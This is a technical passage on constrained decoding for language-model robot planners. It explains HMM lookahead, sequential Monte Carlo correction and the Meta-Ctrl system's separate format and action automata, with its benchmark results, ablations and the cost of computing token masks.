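In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) estimate h without learning anything about the particular constraint. Ordinary masking distorts the model's distribution and can also run out of tokens before it reaches a valid ending. They first correct the token shortage with a length-aware mask like Asadulaev's, which is still a yes-or-no test.

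To turn the test into a probability, they add a hidden Markov model, a much simpler text generator that moves at random among a fixed number of hidden states and writes one token from each. They train it on text sampled from the language model, so that it imitates the model roughly. Its next state depends only on its current one, so a program can add up the probabilities of all continuations without listing them. For a deterministic automaton, the calculation amounts to

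$$\beta_t(z,q) = \sum_{z'} A(z,z') \sum_v B(z',v)\, \beta_{t+1}(z', \delta(q,v)).$$

Here β_t(z, q) is the probability that the automaton will be in an accepting state at the token limit, given that after t tokens the generator is in hidden state z and the automaton is in state q. A(z, z′) is the probability of moving from z to z′, B(z′, v) is the probability of generating token v in state z′, and δ is the automaton's transition function. The program starts at the token limit, where β is 1 for accepting states and 0 for all others, and works backwards. During decoding, it averages β over the hidden states the generator might be in to estimate h for every candidate token.

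Because the generator is a rough imitation, Dang and colleagues use the lookahead to propose tokens and then correct the result with sequential Monte Carlo. The decoder writes several drafts, called particles, in parallel. After each token, it gives every draft a weight that corrects for the difference between the proposal and the target distribution. It then draws a new set in proportion to the weights, copying some drafts and dropping others.

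With plain masking as the proposal, the weight at each step is Z_t, the probability left after masking, before rescaling. Of ten drafts in the example with A and B, nine would typically start with A and one with B. After the second action, each of the nine has a weight of 0.01 and the other has a weight of 0.9, so A's share of the total is 0.09/0.99, again 9 percent. But the correction works only if at least one draft starts with B. All the drafts start with A 66 percent of the time with four drafts, and 19 percent of the time with sixteen. A proposal with accurate lookahead would start 91 percent of its drafts with B, so four would nearly always be enough. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin and LeBrun, 2025) also uses weights of this kind, but speeds up the proposal by testing only the tokens the model draws instead of the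 whole vocabulary.

Dang and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 function-calling tasks, in which a model has to name a function and its arguments in an exact format. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a limit of 128 tokens. In the JSON format, plain masking with sixteen drafts left 4.6 percent of outputs invalid, and the length-aware mask left none. With sixteen drafts, accuracy rose from 69.7 percent with plain masking to 71.6 percent with the largest hidden Markov model. Some of that gain must come from finishing within the limit rather than from restoring the model's preferences.

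In a second test, the model wrote SQL queries for 500 questions. This test separates the two effects better because it includes the length-aware mask on its own.

| Proposal | 1 draft | 4 drafts | 8 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain masking | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Length-aware masking | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| With lookahead | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% |

Plain masking scores 7.4 points higher with eight drafts than with one, a much larger gain than any change of proposal gives at eight drafts. With 500 questions, differences of one or two points could be chance. Lookahead does worst with a single draft, as Dang and colleagues expected, because nothing then corrects the hidden Markov model's errors. Their proposal blends that model's next-token probabilities with the language model's, so some of the simpler model's poor language probably gets into the text.

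Lookahead also takes the most compute. On one H100 GPU, plain masking took 1.08 times as long per token as unconstrained decoding, length-aware masking 1.10 times, and lookahead between 3.1 and 10.2 times, depending on the number of hidden states in its hidden Markov model. Preparing that model took about two GPU hours to sample two million training texts and another 0.2 to 3 to train on them. A robot's owner would do this only once, since the hidden Markov model imitates the language model and works with any automaton. Yidou-Weng and colleagues use this kind of lookahead for robot plans in *Meta-Ctrl*.

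The size of the automaton is another limit. The SQL grammar's nondeterministic automaton, which can be in several states at once, had about 32,000 states, and the program ran out of memory while building the deterministic version. Dang and colleagues therefore allow nondeterministic automata, but their lookahead then counts a text once for every path that accepts it, and the weights have to correct for this too. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) counts each text only once, by estimating the total from samples. SELP's automata average about 350 states, far below this limit. For a robot, the prompt may be the greater difficulty, because a general imitation of the model has no information about the rooms and objects the prompt describes. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) addresses this by using a neural network to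 adjust the hidden Markov model to the text so far.

### When the shift matters

The probability that a plan has a given feature, such as visiting a particular room first, can't differ between masking and whole-plan rejection by more than the share of plans the model gets wrong without a mask. Both methods leave every accepted plan at least as likely as before, and differ only in how they redistribute the probability of the rejected plans. SELP's trained drone planner satisfied the specification 80.8 percent of the time without a mask, so if its formulas were right, the difference could be at most 19 percentage points on average. For the untrained model, which complied 5.2 percent of the time, the limit is 95 points. Training the planner therefore also limits how much the mask can distort its plans.

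Masking seems to do modest damage when the constraint concerns only format. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open models on problems in mathematics, science and logic, requiring answers in formats such as JSON. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Robot rules are likely to do more harm, because they forbid actions as well as formats, and the model's preferred plan may have no permitted version.

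An overly strict constraint does the most harm. The type checker that Biagiola and colleagues studied rejected 982 of 4,231 programs that a small model had written without constraints and that compiled without errors. The best of their six models solved 72.3 percent of one set of programming problems with that checker in the decoder and 82.3 percent without it. When they used a complete checker for a simpler language, constrained decoding outperformed unconstrained decoding by 2.5 percent for a large model and by up to 54 percent for a small one. For a robot, the equivalent of an incomplete checker is a formula that forbids more than the user intended.

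Training can adapt the model to the constraint. Biagiola and colleagues rewarded the same model for programs that passed the strict checker, and its score under the mask rose by 5.3 points, about half of what it had lost. *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the mask on during training and rewards the finished outputs, so the model can learn which permitted tokens lead to good results.

Whether a robot should follow the model's preferences depends on why the model's plans fail after A. Suppose a user asks for coffee and a rule forbids using the machine in the kitchen. A is "Goto kitchen". After A, the model nearly always uses the forbidden machine, but one time in a hundred it picks up tea instead. B is "Goto break_room", where there is another coffee machine. If the formula contains only the rule, masking brings the user tea 90 percent of the time. Whole-plan rejection usually brings coffee, because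 it preserves the model's common-sense preference for plans that fulfill the request.

Masking can also work better with the same numbers. Suppose the robot has to take a box from the office to the lab and wash before it enters the lab. A is "Goto office", after which the model picks up the box but forgets to wash 99 times out of 100. B is "Goto washroom", after which it usually goes straight to the lab without the box. If the formula covers only the washing and the lab, whole-plan rejection leaves the box behind in about 91 percent of plans, because it discards most plans that begin with A. Masking keeps A and prevents the robot from entering the lab unwashed. In both examples, adding the coffee or the box to the formula is a more reliable fix.

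## Meta-Ctrl: separate automata for text format and for actions

In the coffee and box examples, the more reliable fix was to put the goal into the formula. Meta-Ctrl, which Yidou-Weng and colleagues published in August 2026, does this for household tasks. Its constraint covers the task's goal and the preconditions of every action, and its decoder uses lookahead to choose among the permitted continuations. A single automaton that tracks both the state of a house and the brackets and quotation marks in the model's output is far too large to use, so Meta-Ctrl keeps two automata, one that reads tokens and one that reads whole actions.

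### The rule from Ctrl-G

Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, introduced the decoding rule that Meta-Ctrl builds on. Their method, Ctrl-G, scores each candidate for the next token x_t as

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \alpha) \;\propto\; p_{LM}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot p_{HMM}(\alpha \mid x_{\le t}).$$

The first factor is the language model's probability for the token. The second estimates how likely the finished text is to satisfy the constraint α if the model writes this token now. Ctrl-G gets this estimate from a hidden Markov model, a simple imitation of the language model that Dang and colleagues later used for their own lookahead. As in their method, the calculation runs backwards from the length limit. The amount of computation grows with the length of the text, the number of transitions in the automaton and the square of the number of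 hidden states.

The guarantee doesn't depend on how well the hidden Markov model imitates the language model. If no continuation of a token satisfies the constraint, the sum of the satisfying continuations' probabilities has no terms, so it is exactly zero and the token scores zero. A poor imitation can only make the decoder rank the permitted tokens badly, provided the hidden Markov model doesn't give probability zero to a token that a valid plan needs. The decoder would then lose that plan. Keeping all of the model's probabilities positive, even if small, prevents this.

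Zhang and colleagues compare Ctrl-G with masking on a sentence that must end in "in the park". A masking tool let the model write about something else, then added the phrase after a full stop. Ctrl-G produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park". In a larger test, people rated story continuations that had to follow rules about length and required phrases. A 7-billion-parameter model with Ctrl-G followed the rules and wrote acceptable text in 92 percent of cases, compared with 56 percent for GPT-4 without a decoder constraint.

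### Why one automaton is too large

Constraints such as "end with this phrase" need small automata. A robot plan has to follow two much larger sets of rules.

The first set concerns format. For VirtualHome, the household simulator that Yang and colleagues also used, the model writes its plan as JSON, with entries such as "GRAB" followed by an object's name and number. The program builds the format automaton from the list of objects in the prompt, so the model can name only objects that are in the scene.

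The second set models the world. For VirtualHome, the action automaton tracks where the robot is, what it holds in each hand, its posture, the direction it faces, and whether each object is open, switched on or plugged in. It uses this to check preconditions. For example, the robot needs a free hand to grab something and must hold an object before it can put it anywhere. SELP's path test and Safety Chip's monitor lack such a model. The automaton would detect the locking office door if someone had written the lock into its rules.

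Yidou-Weng and colleagues considered merging the two into a single automaton over tokens. It would have to track the state of the whole house even while the model was halfway through the word "dishwasher", so it would need a copy of every format state for every state of the world. The number of world states is already large, because each additional door or switch doubles it.

| Median VirtualHome task | One automaton | Two automata |
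|---|---|---|
| States | 350 million | 57,000 |
| Operations | 1,720 trillion | 922 billion |
| Memory for the lookahead | 107 TB | 1.6 GB |

The state counts are consistent with two automata of about 50,000 and 7,000 states, which add up to 57,000 and multiply to 350 million. The lookahead needs a number for every pair of automaton state and hidden state at every position in the text. With 128 hidden states, the merged automaton needs about 45 billion numbers per position, or about 180 GB at four bytes each. A few hundred positions bring the total to 107 TB.

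### Meta-tokens

A grounded action is an action with its objects filled in, such as OPEN(dishwasher). Meta-Ctrl treats each grounded action as a single symbol, which Yidou-Weng and colleagues call a meta-token. A parser reads the text as the model generates it and emits one meta-token whenever the model finishes an action. The action automaton changes state only when it receives a meta-token, so its states don't have to encode how actions are spelled.

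The decoder still has to choose one token at a time, and in the middle of an action it may not be clear which action the model is writing. The rule therefore adds up the possibilities:

$$p(\alpha \mid x_{\le t}) = \sum_{a} p(a \mid x_{\le t}) \cdot p(\gamma \mid x_{\le t}, a) \cdot p_{meta}(\beta \mid a_{<l}, a).$$

Here a is an action that the current text could become, and a_{<l} is the list of finished actions. The format constraint is γ, and the action constraint is β. The first term is the probability that the model is writing action a, the second is the probability that the text will be well-formed, and the third is the probability that the plan will satisfy the action constraint after a.

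Splitting the calculation this way is exact provided that each sequence of actions has only one tokenization. A tokenizer can usually split a word in several ways, so the format automaton permits only the standard split. The values in the formula are still estimates, which come from two hidden Markov models, one over tokens and one over actions.

Yidou-Weng and colleagues argue that the split also makes the imitation more accurate, because the hidden Markov model over actions works with 132 symbols instead of 128,000 tokens. They measure its fit as 16.7 times better per action than that of the model over tokens. This somewhat overstates the improvement, since the model over tokens also has to predict every bracket and quotation mark.

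### Opening the dishwasher

One of the Meta-Ctrl robot tasks is to put a blue mug, a white cup and a gray pot into a closed dishwasher. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, grabs the mug and tries to put it in while the door is shut. With Meta-Ctrl, the same model opens the dishwasher first and then alternates between grabbing a dish and putting it in.

At the start of the plan, the format automaton permits any token that begins the name of an action. The action automaton is in a state where the door is closed, the gripper is empty and all three dishes are outside. A token that could only lead to "PUTIN" scores zero, because the robot isn't holding anything.

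GRAB(blue mug) breaks no precondition, and the robot could still finish the task afterwards, if necessary by setting the mug down again to open the door. A mask would therefore leave the model free to start with it. Lookahead can change the choice. Suppose the model gives GRAB(blue mug) a probability of 0.8 and OPEN(dishwasher) 0.2, and the estimated chance of finishing an acceptable plan is 0.01 after the first and 0.06 after the second. The products are 0.008 and 0.012, so the decoder opens the door. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

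While the model writes "OPEN" and "dishwasher", only the format automaton changes state. When the model completes the action, the parser emits OPEN(dishwasher) and the action automaton records that the door is open. PUTIN(blue mug, dishwasher) then becomes possible once the robot holds the mug. After the mug is in, the decoder still prevents the plan from ending because the cup and the pot are still outside the dishwasher.

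The sum over possible actions matters when action names start the same way. If the robot holds the mug in front of a closed door, the token "PUT" could lead to PUTIN, which is forbidden, or to PUTON(blue mug, stool), which is allowed. A plain token mask would permit "PUT" at its full probability, even if the model was likely to continue with PUTIN. This is how a mask sent the robot to the red box in the earlier example. Meta-Ctrl counts only the share of the probability of "PUT" that leads to PUTON.

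Meta-Ctrl always takes the highest-scoring token rather than sampling, so it doesn't reproduce the distribution that whole-plan rejection would produce, even where its estimates are accurate.

### Results in simulated homes

The main tests come from the benchmark in *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which is built on two simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. In action sequencing, the model writes the robot's actions. In subgoal decomposition, it writes a series of intermediate states, and a search program looks for actions that reach them. Task success means the plan reaches the goal, and execution success means the simulator can carry out every step. BEHAVIOR has stricter preconditions and longer plans, which average 14.6 steps compared with 8.8 in VirtualHome.

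In the table, each cell gives task success and then execution success, in percent.

| Model | VirtualHome: actions | VirtualHome: subgoals | BEHAVIOR: actions | BEHAVIOR: subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 21.3 / 23.6 | 48.8 / 58.0 | 10 / 16 | 22 / 29 |
| Llama 3 8B with Meta-Ctrl | 90.4 / 97.7 | 89.9 / 93.5 | 34 / 89 | 36 / 66 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 74.4 / 80.3 | 72.5 / 82.2 | 40 / 51 | 27 / 36 |
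| gpt-oss-20B with Meta-Ctrl | 86.6 / 94.1 | 82.3 / 86.4 | 40 / 90 | 41 / 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9 / 86.2 | 90.8 / 93.8 | 74 / 81 | 61 / 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1 / 75.7 | 91.7 / 93.5 | 84 / 89 | 73 / 79 |

With Meta-Ctrl, a small model from 2024 outperforms all nine newer models that Yidou-Weng and colleagues tested on VirtualHome action sequencing. On BEHAVIOR, Meta-Ctrl makes most of the small model's plans executable, but the large models reach the goal about twice as often. Yidou-Weng and colleagues attribute the weaker result on BEHAVIOR to the prompts. VirtualHome's prompts list each object's properties, such as whether it opens or has a plug, and 82 percent of the preconditions in the reference plans follow from the prompt, compared with 24 percent for BEHAVIOR.

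Li and colleagues give the planner the goal in formal notation, so these tests don't involve translating a user's words. They test translation separately. The best of their 18 models, o1-preview, scored only 42.7 percent on VirtualHome by a measure that penalizes both missing and unnecessary goals. Models often included intermediate steps in the goal, such as an open freezer for the task of drinking water, which would lead Meta-Ctrl to leave the freezer open.

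A third benchmark, WAH-NL, has 100 tasks in VirtualHome, such as putting away groceries. Llama 3.1 8B solved 47 of them with Meta-Ctrl and none without it. Meta-Ctrl also raised the share of subgoals reached from 2.2 to 70.5 percent and the share of plans that ran to the end from 1 to 100 percent. The format constraint alone accounted for 1.5 points of the rise in subgoals reached.

Yidou-Weng and colleagues compare the 70.5 percent with 34.2 percent for GPT-4, which the benchmark's creators, Choi, Yoon and colleagues, reported in *LoTa-Bench* (2024). The two results aren't directly comparable, because Choi and colleagues' planner worked from instructions that crowdworkers wrote in ordinary English, while Meta-Ctrl received the exact goals. The executors also differ. *LoTa-Bench* also restricts decoding to skills from a fixed list, but it doesn't track whether a skill is possible at that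 moment. *STEP Planner* (2025), which also starts from English instructions and can revise its plan during execution, reached about 62 percent of subgoals and solved 40 percent of tasks.

### Results on a robot arm

The xArm7 is a robot arm with a single gripper. Yidou-Weng and colleagues mounted one at a table, with a depth camera and separate programs to find and grasp objects. They ran eight demonstrations and measured three tasks, with 20 repetitions each.

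| Task | Valid plans, Llama 3 8B alone | Valid plans, Meta-Ctrl | Task carried out, Meta-Ctrl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a donut in a canister | 2 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Pick up a block from under another | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Stack dishes by size | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

The 60 valid plans follow from the design, so they provide little information. The decoder is also deterministic, so the same description of the table always gives the same plan. The repetitions mainly test the camera and the gripper, which caused nine failures in 60 attempts.

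The demonstrations show more about how the constraint changes plans. In one, the robot has to move tools from boxes to shelves, and the unconstrained model moves the boxes instead. With Meta-Ctrl, the action automaton contains the correct goal, so grabbing a box brings the plan no closer to acceptance, and the robot takes the pliers and the screwdriver. In another, the robot has to arrange a bowl, bread, a carton of milk and a can of tuna on a stool. The unconstrained model tries to grab the milk while the robot is still holding the bread. With Meta-Ctrl, the robot first frees its gripper by putting the bread in the bowl, which the constraint permits but the user may not have wanted.

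### What produces the gain

The ablation uses Llama 3 8B as the language model and varies how the decoder uses the automata. "Search" removes the model and runs a breadth-first search through the automata until it finds an accepted plan. "Uniform lookahead" replaces the trained hidden Markov model over actions with one that treats all actions as equally likely.

| Method | VirtualHome: actions | VirtualHome: subgoals | BEHAVIOR: actions | BEHAVIOR: subgoals |
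|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format mask alone | 1.4 / 97.3 | 0.0 / 96.0 | 12 / 20 | 19 / 31 |
| Search, no language model | 83.8 / 93.1 | 72.5 / 79.0 | 31 / 77 | 52 / 64 |
| Both automata, masking | 81.7 / 87.5 | 88.7 / 92.6 | 33 / 85 | 38 / 51 |
| Both automata, uniform lookahead | 90.7 / 97.7 | 88.4 / 93.2 | 36 / 89 | 41 / 59 |
| Both automata, trained lookahead | 90.4 / 97.7 | 89.9 / 93.5 | 34 / 89 | 36 / 66 |

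With the format mask alone, nearly every plan in VirtualHome runs without an error, but almost none achieves anything. In one example, the task is to turn on a light, and the model writes only that the robot should be next to the light. That is already true when the task begins, so the simulator counts the plan as executed, and the light stays off. The format mask always permits closing the bracket early, and the model does so. The unconstrained model often breaks the format but still completes 21.3 percent of the action tasks. Execution success is therefore a poor measure by itself, because a plan that does nothing can still run without an error.

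Adding the action automaton fixes this, since the model can't end the plan until the encoded goals are reached. Most of the improvement seems to come from that automaton. On VirtualHome action sequencing, the search without a language model solves 83.8 percent of tasks, more than eight of the nine newer models do. Masking with the language model solves slightly fewer. Yidou-Weng and colleagues credit the language model with the 6.9 points between search and uniform lookahead, and with about 16 points on VirtualHome subgoals, because it chooses objects and sequences that a person would find sensible. But the language model makes the result worse on BEHAVIOR subgoals, where the search solves 52 tasks and Meta-Ctrl solves 36.

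They also ran Fast Downward, a classical planner, with the benchmark's formal description of actions. It solved 47.2 percent of VirtualHome's action tasks and 13 percent of BEHAVIOR's. They conclude that encoding constraints works better than a full world model when knowledge is incomplete. A simpler reading is that the action description was wrong, since the planner found a plan for nearly every problem but the simulator didn't always behave as described. The search through Meta-Ctrl's own automata is also a form of classical planning, and it did well on VirtualHome.

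Lookahead raises task success by nine points over masking on VirtualHome action sequencing. On the other three sets, the difference is at most three points in either direction, which could be chance. But on BEHAVIOR subgoals, 66 percent of plans run with the trained version of lookahead, compared with 51 percent with masking.

The uniform version does about as well as the trained one, even though it can't restore the language model's own preferences among accepted plans, which is what lookahead is supposed to do. It estimates the chance that a random sequence of actions would be accepted, so it favors actions that bring the goal closer. If there are 100 equally likely actions and one particular action would finish the task, a random choice has a 1 in 100 chance of finishing it on the next step. If two particular actions are needed, the chance of finishing in two steps is 1 in 10,000. A step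 that brings the goal one action closer therefore gets a boost of roughly 100 times, ignoring detours, which is enough to override most of the language model's preferences. The gain over masking is then evidence for steering towards the goal, not for the argument about distorted preferences.

Other findings fit this reading. Yidou-Weng and colleagues adapted the uniform version to two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, changing fewer than 100 lines of code for each. Alone, these models solved 50.8 and 47.5 percent of VirtualHome's action tasks. With Meta-Ctrl, they solved 90.7 and 89.4 percent, almost the same as the much weaker Llama 3 8B with Meta-Ctrl, so the choice of language model hardly mattered. Replacing the trained hidden Markov model over tokens with a uniform one left 273 of 342 plans identical, and most of the others differed only in near-synonyms such as FIND and WALK.

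The third finding is that training the hidden Markov model to imitate the language model faithfully can hurt planning. In about 100 million tokens of sampled text, Llama 3 never wrote the actions SLEEP or PLUGIN, though some tasks require them. A hidden Markov model trained on that text, unlike a uniform one, gives such actions almost no probability, so the lookahead steers away from steps that the goal needs.

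If the benefit comes from steering, a search could steer the model as well. *SEM-CTRL* (2025) uses a tree search over tokens, guided by a grammar with logical rules, and its tests include block-stacking.

### When the encoded rules are wrong

Meta-Ctrl guarantees that a plan satisfies the encoded constraint, but on BEHAVIOR that constraint is partly guesswork, because the prompts don't state which objects can be opened, switched on or filled with water. Yidou-Weng and colleagues look these properties up in the benchmark's public object taxonomy and add a few general rules. One rule prevents the robot from opening buckets and baskets because they have no lid, although some of the benchmark's reference plans do open them.

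Altogether, the specification rejects 17 of the 100 reference plans. When Meta-Ctrl finds that no plan can satisfy the action automaton, it drops that automaton and decodes with the format constraint alone. This makes sense for a benchmark, where a bad plan does no harm and might succeed. On a robot, however, it removes the protection just when every possible plan would break the rules. Safety Chip aborted when its rules contradicted the task. A user of Meta-Ctrl would probably want it to do the same, which would be a small change.

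The 17 rejected plans explain only part of the low scores on BEHAVIOR. With Llama 3 8B, Meta-Ctrl reached the goal in 34 of 100 action-sequencing tasks. If only those 17 tasks fell back to format-only decoding, at least 49 of the remaining 83 plans satisfied the action automaton but missed the benchmark's goal. In those cases, the automaton must represent the goal or the actions' effects differently from the simulator. The program can also drop individual goals from the automaton, which then accepts plans that don't reach them. A similar mismatch must occur on WAH-NL, where all 100 plans ran to the end but 53 missed part of the goal.

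On the real robot, the automaton's starting state comes from camera observations. If a closed dishwasher is mistaken for an open one, the plan will skip OPEN(dishwasher), satisfy every encoded precondition and fail at the first PUTIN. Meta-Ctrl writes the whole plan before the robot moves, so it can't correct the error during execution, whereas a monitor that checks each action against new observations could. Yidou-Weng and colleagues suggest tracking several possible world states, each with a probability, but haven't built this.

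The published automata cover preconditions and goals but not user rules, such as washing before entering the lab. Such a rule could in principle be added as another automaton, because two automata can be combined into one that accepts only what both accept. The automaton for the washing rule has four states, so adding it would at most quadruple the number of states in the action automaton. A long list of rules would multiply that number many times over.

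### Time, and a missing comparison

Lookahead adds almost no time per token. Llama 3 8B took a median of 20.6 milliseconds per token with Meta-Ctrl and 20.9 without, over 12 VirtualHome tasks. The hidden Markov models have only 128 states each, far fewer than the ones that slowed decoding three- to tenfold in the SQL and function-calling work. Building the two automata takes a median of 2.3 seconds for the format and 0.7 for the actions. A typical plan of 43 tokens takes less than a second to write, so most of the wait comes before the first token. The lookahead over actions covers at most 40 actions, and only one of the benchmark's 880 tasks needs more.

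None of the baselines samples several plans from the same model and keeps one that the automaton accepts, so it isn't clear how much of the gain requires control during decoding. On VirtualHome action sequencing, Llama 3 8B alone succeeds 21.3 percent of the time. If every attempt at every task had that chance of success, ten attempts per task would solve 91 percent of the tasks, as many as Meta-Ctrl does.

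The real figure would be lower, because the successes are concentrated in the easier tasks and the model repeats itself. When Yidou-Weng and colleagues sampled training text for BEHAVIOR at a low temperature, 95,665 samples from 70 prompts contained only 58 different sequences of action symbols. A higher temperature gave much more variety but still didn't produce the missing actions, such as PLUGIN. *Structured Self-Consistency* (2026), which relies on agreement among several sampled answers instead of an automaton, roughly indicates how much extra samples can help on the same benchmark. For two other models, it raised task success in action sequencing from 14.4 to 32.6 percent and from 32.5 to 35.7 percent. Llama 3.1 8B alone solved none of the 100 WAH-NL tasks, so a checker would probably have to reject a great many of its plans there before finding one to accept.

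## What it costs to run the automaton inside the decoder

Meta-Ctrl takes about three seconds to build its automata and then less than a second to write the plan. Other systems divide their time differently but do the same kinds of work. A program translates the rules into an automaton and prepares it for the model's vocabulary. It then finds the allowed tokens at every step, and the model runs, usually once per token. A system that rejects text also spends time generating the text it discards.

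### An index from states to tokens

The simplest way to build a mask is to test every token in the vocabulary at every step, which for Qwen3.5 means about 248,000 tests per token written. Willard and Louf (2023) noticed in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* that the results depend only on the automaton's current state. A program can therefore run all the tests before the model starts and store a list of allowed tokens for each state. During decoding it only looks up the list, and the average lookup time doesn't grow with the vocabulary.

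*Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) writes the list for state q as

$$V_{valid}(q) = \{\, w \in V \mid \delta^*(q, w) \in Q_{live} \,\}.$$

Here δ* runs the automaton through all the characters of token w, and Q_live is the set of states from which some path leads to acceptance.

For the washing task, suppose the vocabulary has only nine tokens: "Goto", " office", " washroom", " wash", "room", " lab", " l", "ab" and "the". (Tokens often include the space before a word.) The index then looks like this:

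| Text of the current action so far | Allowed before washing | Allowed after washing |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | "Goto" | "Goto" |
| "Goto" | " office", " washroom", " wash" | the same, plus " lab" and " l" |
| "Goto wash" | "room" | "room" |
| "Goto l" | (never reached) | "ab" |

The table shows why tokens that don't match action names cause trouble. The token " l" doesn't name a place, but the decoder has to forbid it until the robot has washed, because it can only lead to "lab". Tokens can also spell "washroom" in two ways, and both need entries. A real vocabulary may contain a token such as "room," that finishes one action and starts the separator before the next. The rule automaton then has to change state in the middle of the token before the program can check the remaining characters.

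### Preparing the index

The token index has one entry for each pair of automaton state and vocabulary token. At three bytes per entry, Asadulaev gives its size as 77 MB for an automaton with 104 states and 1.5 GB for one with 1,970.

SELP's drone automata average 354 states, but they read whole actions. If spelling out the action names took 100 character positions, an automaton that merged spelling with the rules would have 35,400 states, and its table would take up about 26 GB. Meta-Ctrl avoids this growth by keeping the two in separate automata. Asadulaev's method stores no table. At each step, the graphics processor (GPU) runs every token through the automaton in parallel, starting from the current state. On an Apple M2 Pro laptop this takes 7 to 18 microseconds, compared with 7 to 15 milliseconds for a model run. At 512 bytes per state, the merged automaton would take up about 18 MB.

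A robot's action names form a fixed list, which makes the index easier to build. Xu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, store such a list as a trie, a tree in which names that start the same way share a branch. They find every place in the tree where a vocabulary token fits, including tokens that span several characters. With Qwen3-8B's vocabulary, preparation takes 30 to 40 milliseconds for lists of 10 to 10,000 names. Most of that work depends only on the vocabulary, so a program can do it once and reuse the result. A robot planner would probably have time to build a separate trie for every state of its rule automaton.

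Preparation time matters most when the rules change with every request, as they do when each user command produces a new formula. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong et al., 2026) studies the equivalent problem for software agents that get a different set of tools with each request. The earlier system, XGrammar, prepares the whole grammar in advance, which took over 1,000 milliseconds in the paper's test. XGrammar-2 took about 10 milliseconds. It prepares most states only when the model reaches them, and it reuses the parts that different grammars share. When each request drew 100 tools at random from a pool of 1,908, no complete grammar repeated, but XGrammar-2 could reuse 80 percent of the parts. Robot commands should offer similar savings, since the rules change while the action names stay the same.

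Preparing states late moves some of the work into the decoding loop. In an ablation on JSON formats, this change alone cut preparation time from 4,960 to 612 milliseconds but raised the time per mask from 46 to 722 microseconds. Reusing shared parts and compressing repetitive ones then brought preparation time down to 5 milliseconds and the time per mask to 126 microseconds.

These engines need the complete set of rules before the model starts writing. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) deals with grammars that change after the model has written part of its text, as would happen if a user added a rule in the middle of a plan.

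### Time per token

A well-built decoder computes the mask on the main processor while the GPU runs the model. *Attention Meets Reachability* gives the time for one step as

$$T_{step} = \max\{T_{model}, T_{mask}\} + T_{sync} + T_{select},$$

where T_sync is the time the two processors spend waiting for each other and T_select is the time to choose a token. If a model run takes 10 milliseconds, a mask that takes 0.1 milliseconds adds nothing, unless the GPU has to stop and wait for it. The waiting can cost much more than the mask. On the M2 Pro, a common engine called llguidance wrote 103 tokens per second with a mask computed on the main processor, while the same model wrote 137 without a constraint.

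XGrammar-2's end-to-end test ran on an Nvidia RTX 5090 and used function calls rather than robot plans. The table gives output tokens per second for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Requests processed together | XGrammar | XGrammar-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | 96 |
| 16 | 525 | 920 |
| 128 | 738 | 1,938 |

Across the models in this test, XGrammar-2 came within 6 percent of the speed of decoding without constraints. The choice of engine matters most in the lower rows, which are the relevant ones for a server that plans for a fleet. A single robot sends one request at a time, and in that case the newer engine is only about 16 percent faster.

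Nobody measured these text-generation times on a robot. The constraints were JSON formats, tool calls and lists of names, so the 10 milliseconds of preparation don't include translating a temporal-logic formula. A robot's onboard computer would run the model more slowly, so computing the mask would probably take a smaller share of the total time.

Plans written as program code take more computation to constrain, because matching nested brackets requires a parser instead of a finite automaton. According to *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026), computing a mask naively for such a grammar can take time proportional to the cube of the text's length. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) classifies parser states in advance and computes masks for programming languages 300 to 700 times faster than the best earlier engine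 it tested.

A constraint can also save time. After "Goto wash", the only allowed token is "room", so the decoder can write it without running the model. Asadulaev adds such forced text to the next model run that is needed anyway. This adds little time, because a run on the laptop spends most of its time reading the model's weights from memory, and processing eight tokens takes only 1.6 times as long as processing one. Six JSON outputs needed 226 model runs, compared with 343 under an ordinary mask, and the total time fell from 3.34 to 1.89 seconds. Robot plans might save even more time, because they repeat a few long names.

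The forced text has to use the tokenizer's usual split into tokens, though. When the split was arbitrary or chosen by the model, the answers matched the model's unconstrained output slightly less often. In one case, "Jean-Luc" became "Just-Luc".

### When the tokens run out

To keep every output within the length limit, Asadulaev's budget rule gives each state q a value *need*(q), the fewest tokens from there to acceptance. Leaving out forced text, the rule is

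$$need(q) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } q \text{ is accepting} \\ \min_t \, cost(q,t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad cost(q,t) = 1 + need(\delta^*(q,t)).$$

With r tokens left, the decoder allows t only if cost(q, t) is at most r. A shortest-path calculation finds every value of *need* before decoding starts.

Suppose the washing robot has a limit of seven tokens, not counting separators between actions. The shortest plan, "Goto washroom, Goto lab", takes four tokens. The model starts with "Goto" and then ranks " office" highest whenever the next token must be a place.

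| Written so far | Tokens left | Next token | Tokens needed, including this one | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goto | 6 | " office" | 5 | yes |
| Goto office, Goto | 4 | " office" | 5 | no |
| Goto office, Goto | 4 | " wash" | 4 | yes |
| Goto office, Goto | 4 | " washroom" | 3 | yes |
| Goto office, Goto washroom, Goto | 2 | " office" | 3 | no |
| Goto office, Goto washroom, Goto | 2 | " lab" | 1 | yes |

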